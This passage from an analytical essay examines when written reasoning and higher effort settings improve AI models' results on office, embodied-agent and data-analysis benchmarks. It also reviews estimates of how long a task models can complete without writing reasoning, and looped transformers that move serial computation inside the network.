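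Even Sonnet's gain may not come from thinking. In a later post, *Caution* (2026), Mühlbacher warned that the effort setting of Claude 4.6, like that of Opus 4.5, controls more than thinking. At low effort, Opus 4.6 effectively ignored FutureSearch's instructions on how to do research. A model that skips instructions at low effort will appear to benefit from high effort. Opus 4.6 at low effort did score below the older Opus 4.5.

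FutureSearch has a commercial interest in these results because it advertises configurations that give good accuracy for the money. But it also published the results that favor a competitor's more expensive settings, and the scores are precise enough to check its reasoning against, so the interest is a reason to be cautious about the results but not to dismiss them.

### Professional work products

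OpenAI built GDPval to test whether models can produce the documents, spreadsheets and slides that professionals deliver. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by people with an average of 14 years' experience in their field. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average. For the public subset of 220 tasks, experts from the same occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's without being told which was which.

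Experts preferred GPT-4o's work to the human professional's in 12.5% of comparisons, o3's in 35.2% and GPT-5's in 39.0%. The gain from GPT-4o to o3 is 1.34 in log-odds, close to the roughly 1.7 between the same two models on SWE-bench Verified. The comparison is loose because a preference rate is not a success rate, and a model exactly as good as the professional would win only about half the time. Still, the gain is much larger than o1's early gain on software, and access to tools doesn't explain it, because OpenAI gave all its models web search and code execution.

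Patwardhan and colleagues then found that o3 and GPT-5 did better with each increase in reasoning effort, from low to medium to high. GPT-5 lost to the human experts mainly because of formatting errors, so OpenAI wrote a prompt telling it to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting. The share of runs in which it inspected its work rose from 15% to 97%, and experts preferred its work 5 percentage points more often. The prompt also eliminated the black squares that had appeared in over half of its PDFs. To find them, the model had to render the pages and look at them, because reasoning about the document would not reveal them.

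Artificial Analysis runs the same tasks with a language model as judge instead of the experts. The judge was originally Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*. OpenAI's own automated grader agreed with the experts almost as often as they agreed with one another (66% versus 71% of the time), so using a model as judge is a smaller weakness than it may seem. The results are Elo ratings, as in chess, on which a 100-point lead means the judge prefers the stronger model's work in about 64% of comparisons.

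An archived copy of Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* from March 2026 is especially useful because it lists some Claude models with thinking off.

| Model | Thinking | Effort | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | off | low | 1440 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | off | high | 1553 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | on | max | 1633 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | off | high | 1579 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | on | max | 1606 |

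Raising Sonnet's effort with thinking off added 113 points. Turning thinking on and raising effort to maximum together added another 80, so thinking alone accounts for at most part of that gain. The same change added 27 points for Opus, which is within the margin of error of about 40 points either way. As with Opus 4.5 on repository bugs, a model that works more thoroughly gains a lot even with thinking off.

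Newer leaderboards show that scores still rise at the highest effort settings, although they don't list these models with thinking off. In Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, going from xhigh to max effort raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's score from 1742 to 1838 and Claude Fable 5.2's from 1753 to 1830. Claude Opus 5.5's score rose from 1836 to 1866, but the margins of error overlap.

Artificial Analysis' other test of office work, *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, is harder because the agent has to find requirements scattered across thousands of files. It has 91 tasks from four simulated projects, each lasting several weeks. Opus 5.5 scored 1681 at high effort, 1758 at xhigh and 1796 at max, with margins of error of about 10 points. The hidden requirements did not clearly make extra thinking more valuable. The step from xhigh to max added 38 points for Opus 5.5, 44 for Fable 5.2 and 75 for Sonnet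 5.5, compared with 30, 77 and 96 on GDPval-AA, where the prompt gives the full context. The two scales are not identical, so the comparison is rough.

### Precise actions

Thinking seems to help least when the hard part is carrying out an action rather than choosing it. In *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents*, Peng, Bu and colleagues (2026) had vision-language models, which take images as well as text, control a simulated robot. The model sees a picture of a room and replies with a command, such as to move forward 0.5 meters or turn 30 degrees. Warehouse and household robots would need the same skills.

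In separate tests of four skills, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 did better with thinking than without it at perception (listing the objects in view) and planning (choosing the order of steps when the simulator handles the movement). Thinking made them worse at navigation (getting within a meter of a visible object) and alignment (turning to center an object in the view).

Peng and colleagues suggest that reasoning interferes with "intuitive execution", but their main results don't fit a general rule of this kind. OpenAI's o3 had the highest navigation score of the 15 models and the highest alignment score, at 64.2% compared with 7.5% for GPT-4o. Reasoning training evidently doesn't prevent a model from aiming well, so the harm may be specific to how these two models think before each small movement.

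*Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) found that thinking helped phone agents, which tap and swipe through apps, on steps where the model was inconsistent without it. Thinking hurt on steps that the model already got right reliably, because it made the model's choices more variable.

A hypothetical task shows how this can turn a gain into a loss. Suppose a model gets routine steps right 99% of the time and hard steps 70% of the time, and that thinking changes these to 97% and 80%. If every step has to succeed, a task with $n$ routine steps and two hard ones succeeds with probability

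$$P = r^{\,n}\,h^2$$

where $r$ and $h$ are the success rates on routine and hard steps. With 8 routine steps, thinking raises $P$ from 45% to 50%. With 30 routine steps, it lowers $P$ from 36% to 26%. The model thinks equally well in both cases, but the longer task gives it more chances to spoil something easy.

The phone study also found that agents did worse with thinking when they had one attempt at a task, but better when a task counted as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded. Thinking is therefore useful to someone who can run a task eight times and recognize the right result, but more attempts don't help a customer whose agent has already booked the wrong flight.

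### When thinking pays off

Much office work consists of finding out what the task is. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati et al., 2026) tests this with 210 data-analysis tasks for a simulated food delivery company in New York City. The agent has 235 database tables and must submit decisions, such as which accounts to ban for fraud or where to cut a budget. A program calculates what each decision would have earned or cost in the simulation. The agent never sees this result, so it can't improve by trial and error as a coding agent can with a test suite.

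Higher effort settings raised some models' scores a great deal here. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged about 33 points out of 100 at low effort and 59.5 at xhigh, gaining 17.0 points from low to medium, 5.9 from medium to high and 4.0 from high to xhigh. Gemini 3.8 Flash gained 8.6 points from low to medium and showed no detectable gain after that, although it made 197 model calls per task, more than twice as many as Opus. Tomitsuka and colleagues ran each setting only once per task. For Claude models, the gain again includes the effect of extra actions as well as extra thinking.

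High reasoning effort doesn't always make up for a missing fact about the business. In one group of tasks, the agent has to cut $9.6 million from courier bonuses. The basic prompt doesn't mention that the company pays these bonuses to avoid raising courier pay at busy times. GPT-6 Astra at xhigh effort did a careful statistical analysis and cut the bonuses that brought in the fewest hours of work. Its plan lost $86,281, while cutting all the bonuses evenly would have saved about $400,000. Opus 5.5 worked out from the data what the bonuses were for and saved $3.09 million of a possible $3.12 million.

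When the prompt stated the purpose of the bonuses and mentioned that the company had withheld some at random, the average score across all models and settings rose from 18.5 to 61.7. That is a larger gain than Opus 5.5 made on the whole benchmark between its lowest and highest effort. So thinking can uncover a hidden constraint, but not reliably enough to replace stating it in the prompt. OpenAI found something similar on GDPval, where GPT-5 did worse when the prompts were cut to 42% of their length and it had to work out the context itself.

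Where an agent can't test its answer, thinking helps most if it leads the agent to invent a test. One Argo-Bench task depends on who counted as a member when a discount went out. Most failing runs determined membership from contract dates, which are wrong for customers whose card had been declined. GPT-6.1 Sol started the same way, then compared its list with the orders that had actually received a member benefit, found 1,057 that didn't match and started over. By contrast, on a task about counting location reports, GPT-6 Astra noted that its data was incomplete but submitted its count anyway.

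Long policies are a less reliable sign that thinking will help. Customer service agents have to follow many rules, yet thinking added almost nothing to GPT-5.4-mini's retail score, and a page of rules did at least as well as thinking. Thinking helped most in telecom support, where agents also have to follow rules but the situation changes as the customer acts. This suggests that thinking helps with a long policy mainly when the agent has to work out which rule applies while still discovering the facts.

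Extra thinking also did not improve overall results when models had to choose the right tool from a large collection. *ToolSearcher* (2026) compared three general-purpose models with thinking on and off, and thinking improved results only for some categories of request. The paper suggests that the reasoning broadened the search beyond the functions the request needed.

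## How long a task models can do without writing any reasoning

A model with thinking switched off can still reason in the text it writes, so a stricter test is to remove written reasoning altogether.

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, summarizes the largest attempt to measure this, a June 2026 study called *Think Fast* that the three wrote with 18 co-authors. The study extends earlier work on mathematics by one of those co-authors, Ryan Greenblatt. Its test suite includes 897 competition problems labeled "ryan_math", which presumably come from that work.

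### How the study measures difficulty

The researchers tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, agentic tool use and questions related to AI safety. They used prompts and output format restrictions to stop the models from reasoning before answering. On Terminal-Bench, for example, the model could only issue tool calls, and the prompt banned code comments and planning inside print statements. The main results use only the benchmarks with short answers, which the model produces in just a few forward passes.

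Ward and colleagues rated the difficulty of each question in two ways:

- **Human time.** This is how long a person takes with a calculator, pencil and paper. Some benchmarks came with measured times, and the researchers ran small trials for others. For the rest, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the times after seeing examples of real ones.
- **Reasoning tokens.** OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model, attempted each question eight times. The rating is the smallest number of reasoning tokens in any successful attempt.

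They then fitted the same kind of curve as METR to each model's results to get its 50% horizon.

Both ratings have weaknesses. Using only the questions with measured human times hardly changes the estimated doubling time (349 days instead of 373), but its 95% interval then runs from 166 to 1,883 days. The token rating can be too low on multiple-choice questions because the shortest successful attempt may have been a lucky guess. Someone guessing among four options would be right at least once in eight attempts 90% of the time.

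### Three minutes without reasoning

| | Human time | o3-mini tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's 50% horizon | about 3 minutes | about 1,500 |
| Doubling time | 373 days | 437 days |
| 95% interval for the doubling time | 167 to 691 days | 341 to 571 days |
| Forecast for 2028 | about 7 minutes | about 3,700 |
| Forecast for 2030 | about 25 minutes | about 12,000 |

The interval for tokens is narrower partly because the researchers did not model uncertainty in the token ratings. The three-minute figure is also very imprecise, with an interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes.

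The token horizon measures how much written reasoning a newer model can do without, not how much serial computation it performs internally. GPT-5.5 can't silently perform 1,500 steps of reasoning, because a forward pass has a fixed number of layers, far too few to reproduce 1,500 successive passes. If GPT-5.5 still answers half of these questions correctly, most of what o3-mini wrote was not a necessary chain of steps. o3-mini may have written out facts that are stored in GPT-5.5's weights, checked work that was already right, or done in sequence what a larger network can do in parallel.

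Doubling times for individual domains range from 246 to 387 days. At those rates, task length would grow about 22-fold over three years in the fastest domain and about 7-fold in the slowest. But the whole range of doubling times fits inside the interval for the overall trend, so it is weak evidence that models' unwritten reasoning improves faster in some fields than in others.

### Did most gains since GPT-4 come from written reasoning?

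Ward and colleagues compare their doubling time of 373 days with one of 182 days for METR's horizons. They say the two trends diverged after GPT-4 because most capability gains since then came from written reasoning rather than from more reasoning in a single forward pass.

The doubling times only just support "most". Over three years, the doubling time of 373 days for models without written reasoning gives 2.9 doublings, and the 182 days for METR's agents gives 6.0. That leaves about half of the agents' doublings for everything else. METR's faster estimate for models since 2023, 131 days, gives 8.4 doublings and leaves nearly two thirds. The interval for the no-CoT trend also includes 182 days, so the first two rates could be the same.

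A bigger problem is that "everything else" includes more than written reasoning. METR's horizons come from agents working on software tasks, while the main no-CoT results come from questions with short answers. The two trends differ in the kind of task and in whether the model can act, as well as in whether it can write out its reasoning. Developers have also trained newer models specifically on multi-step work.

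The study's own agentic tasks are evidence against the claim. Adding them, along with tasks that need longer answers, leaves the doubling time roughly unchanged. But one of the researchers explained in a forum discussion that the agentic tasks raised the estimates most for the newest models, because those models do very well on them. These models can complete some long software tasks by making one tool call after another, with no reasoning in between.

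If so, part of the growth in METR's horizons would have happened without written reasoning. This fits the result for Opus 4.5, which fixed as many repository bugs with extended thinking off as with it on.

However, a tool call is itself text. A model writes a 40-line script token by token, and it can store intermediate results in variable names or in code that does nothing. Banning comments reduces this but can't eliminate it. "No written reasoning" is therefore a looser condition for software agents than for models that answer in one token.

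### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 some of the researchers tested GPT-6 Astra on 37 of the benchmarks, leaving out the multi-turn agentic tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* explains that the suite was almost too easy for the model. It scored at least 98% on 10 benchmarks, compared with 4 for GPT-5.5.

This makes a horizon hard to estimate, because the curve needs long tasks that the model fails. The table shows how much the estimate depends on what the researchers assumed:

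| Method, using the short-answer benchmarks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Real benchmarks only | 2.5 hours | 1 minute |
| Adding ten imaginary benchmarks that Astra always fails | 19 minutes | 1.5 minutes |

The imaginary benchmarks contain tasks that would take people between 2 and 96 hours. With them, the interval for the 50% horizon runs from 8 minutes to an hour. If the benchmarks that Astra had saturated are left out and no imaginary ones are added, the horizon is about 9 minutes. The researchers themselves judge it to be 15 to 40 minutes.

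The argument for the imaginary benchmarks is that Astra fails many short puzzles, so it would surely fail some very long tasks. This is reasonable for tasks of several days, but it is less clear that Astra would score zero on every two-hour task. With one imaginary benchmark instead of ten, the estimate is an hour or more. The data support a lower bound of about 8 minutes much better than any upper bound.

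The 80% horizon changes much less between the two assumptions. Under either one, Astra reliably answers only questions that take a person a minute or two. The 80% horizon is also more useful for judging what the model can do dependably without writing any reasoning.

Astra's range of 8 minutes to an hour lies inside GPT-5.5's range, so the time horizons alone don't prove that Astra improved. Its accuracy on individual benchmarks does, since it matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 and scored 19.5 percentage points higher on average. Some of that gain may come from Astra's new prompt, which was better at getting immediate answers.

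| Benchmark, no written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% | 38 | 1.66 |
| Codeforces problems | 54% | 79% | 25 | 1.16 |
| Shell commands from plain English | 77% | 85% | 8 | 0.53 |
| Predicting test cases | 54% | 98% | 44 | 3.73 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 28% | 92% | 64 | 3.39 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1% | 55% | 54 | 4.80 |
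| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | 6 | 0.30 |

The average gain was similar on the seven mathematics and science benchmarks (14 points) and the six software and security benchmarks (15 points). However, the software questions are short and self-contained, so they resemble contest problems more than repository work. The average gain on the five abstract reasoning benchmarks was 50 points.

Ten months earlier, Opus 4.5 had needed 64,000 thinking tokens to reach 80.0% and 37.6% on the two ARC-AGI sets. Astra beat both scores without writing any reasoning. The puzzles may not be the same, since ARC Prize tested Opus 4.5 on puzzles it keeps off the public web. If the researchers tested Astra on public puzzles, it could have seen some of the answers in training.

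The same follow-up reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated a 30-minute horizon for Astra on mathematics alone. That agrees well with Astra's horizon on the suite's competition problems, which is about 24 minutes, with an interval from 17 to 41. But its horizon is about 90 seconds on Sudoku and 15 seconds on KenKen, a similar puzzle with arithmetic. Mathematics is among Astra's best fields when it writes no reasoning, so the 30-minute figure is weak evidence of its horizon on other work.

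### Which tasks need serial steps

The researchers say that Astra improved most clearly on tasks that require serial reasoning. In one such task, n-hop lookup, the model must follow a chain of references, each leading to the next. GPT-5.5 scored 63%, while Astra made no mistakes even on chains of ten.

Chains of real facts are harder. In a separate informal test, a researcher asked for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one who gave his name to a certain city's airport. The researcher then made the question longer by describing the city less and less directly:

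| How the question identifies the city | Steps needed | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names Belgrade | 3 | 30% | 100% |
| The capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 4 | 0% | 70% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 4% | 62% |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 6 | 0% | 20% |

Someone who knew the facts could answer the longest version in less than two minutes, but Astra usually failed it. The test used four versions of one question, each asked 20 to 50 times, so the exact percentages aren't reliable. Still, a limit on serial steps would produce this kind of decline. The researcher found Astra much better than Sol on other questions of this kind too.

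Extra computation can also help without adding any serial steps. The Astra researchers appended meaningless counting ("1, 2, 3" and so on) to some prompts. With 500 of these filler tokens, Astra's score on competition mathematics rose by 12.4 points, a gain of 0.93 in log-odds. Astra didn't write the filler, but the network processes the filler tokens in parallel and can use the added positions for intermediate work. The number of layers still sets the longest possible chain of computation.

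Part of what a model gains from a long chain of thought in mathematics may therefore come from having more room to compute, rather than from taking more steps in order. The benefit of filler varied by task, and it added only 4.5 points at most on the "hash" benchmark, which the researchers count among the tasks that need serial reasoning.

### Putting more steps inside the forward pass

A developer can also lengthen the forward pass. In a looped transformer, the network sends its intermediate results through the same layers more than once before it produces a token. Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model that runs all 22 of its layers twice. This gives it the depth of 44 layers with the stored weights of only 22, but each pass takes about as much computation as in a 44-layer network.

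Looping helps some tasks more than others. Raschka describes an experiment on a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, leveled off after about eight loops, but its accuracy on school mathematics problems and short programming exercises kept improving with more. So small programming problems, like mathematics, seem to benefit from serial computation when the prompt contains everything the model needs.

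The news site The Information reported that Astra is a looped transformer, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said only that the depth of the computation in its current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka thinks looping is highly likely but that better training and data explain most of Astra's performance. Pachocki's statement supports Raschka's view of training and data, because a depth at most twice GPT-4's can hardly explain all of Astra's progress, so Astra must be doing more with each layer.

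Even running a model's layers several times per token provides much less serial computation than writing a chain of thought. ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, for 192 layers in sequence per token. A plain 48-layer network that writes a 1,500-token chain of thought runs 72,000 layers in sequence. Looping the layers could replace the parts of a written chain that need only a few steps at a time, but a long calculation would still need many passes.

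*From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) describes LLoCoT, a method that replaces written reasoning with a small set of internal vectors that the network refines together over several loops. In the paper's tests on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming exercises, LLoCoT was about as accurate as a model trained to write out its reasoning, and its reasoning phase took about 1/42 as long.

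But total throughput rose by only 9.2%. If throughput tracks running time, written reasoning had taken up less than a tenth of the total, so the reasoning chains LLoCoT replaced were probably short. The result shows that looping can replace brief reasoning about a small function, but not whether it can replace the tens of thousands of tokens a reasoning model may spend on an olympiad problem, or the reasoning needed for work in a repository.

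If developers move serial reasoning into the forward pass, token counts will become a poorer measure of how much a model reasons. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) makes this point with a construction in which the model writes down only every $L$-th step of its computation. With $L = 4$, a calculation of 1,000 steps would leave 250 tokens of reasoning and keep the other 750 steps inside the network. The construction shows that such networks can represent the hidden steps, but the paper warns that ordinary pre-training may not teach them, because nothing in the training text shows what they should be.

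Comparisons between thinking on and thinking off would also become harder to interpret. If a looped model fixed just as many bugs with thinking off, repository work might need little deliberation, or the network might have already deliberated internally. The paper suggests treating the number of loops as an explicit budget. If developers let testers change it, testers could vary the serial computation while keeping the written reasoning fixed.
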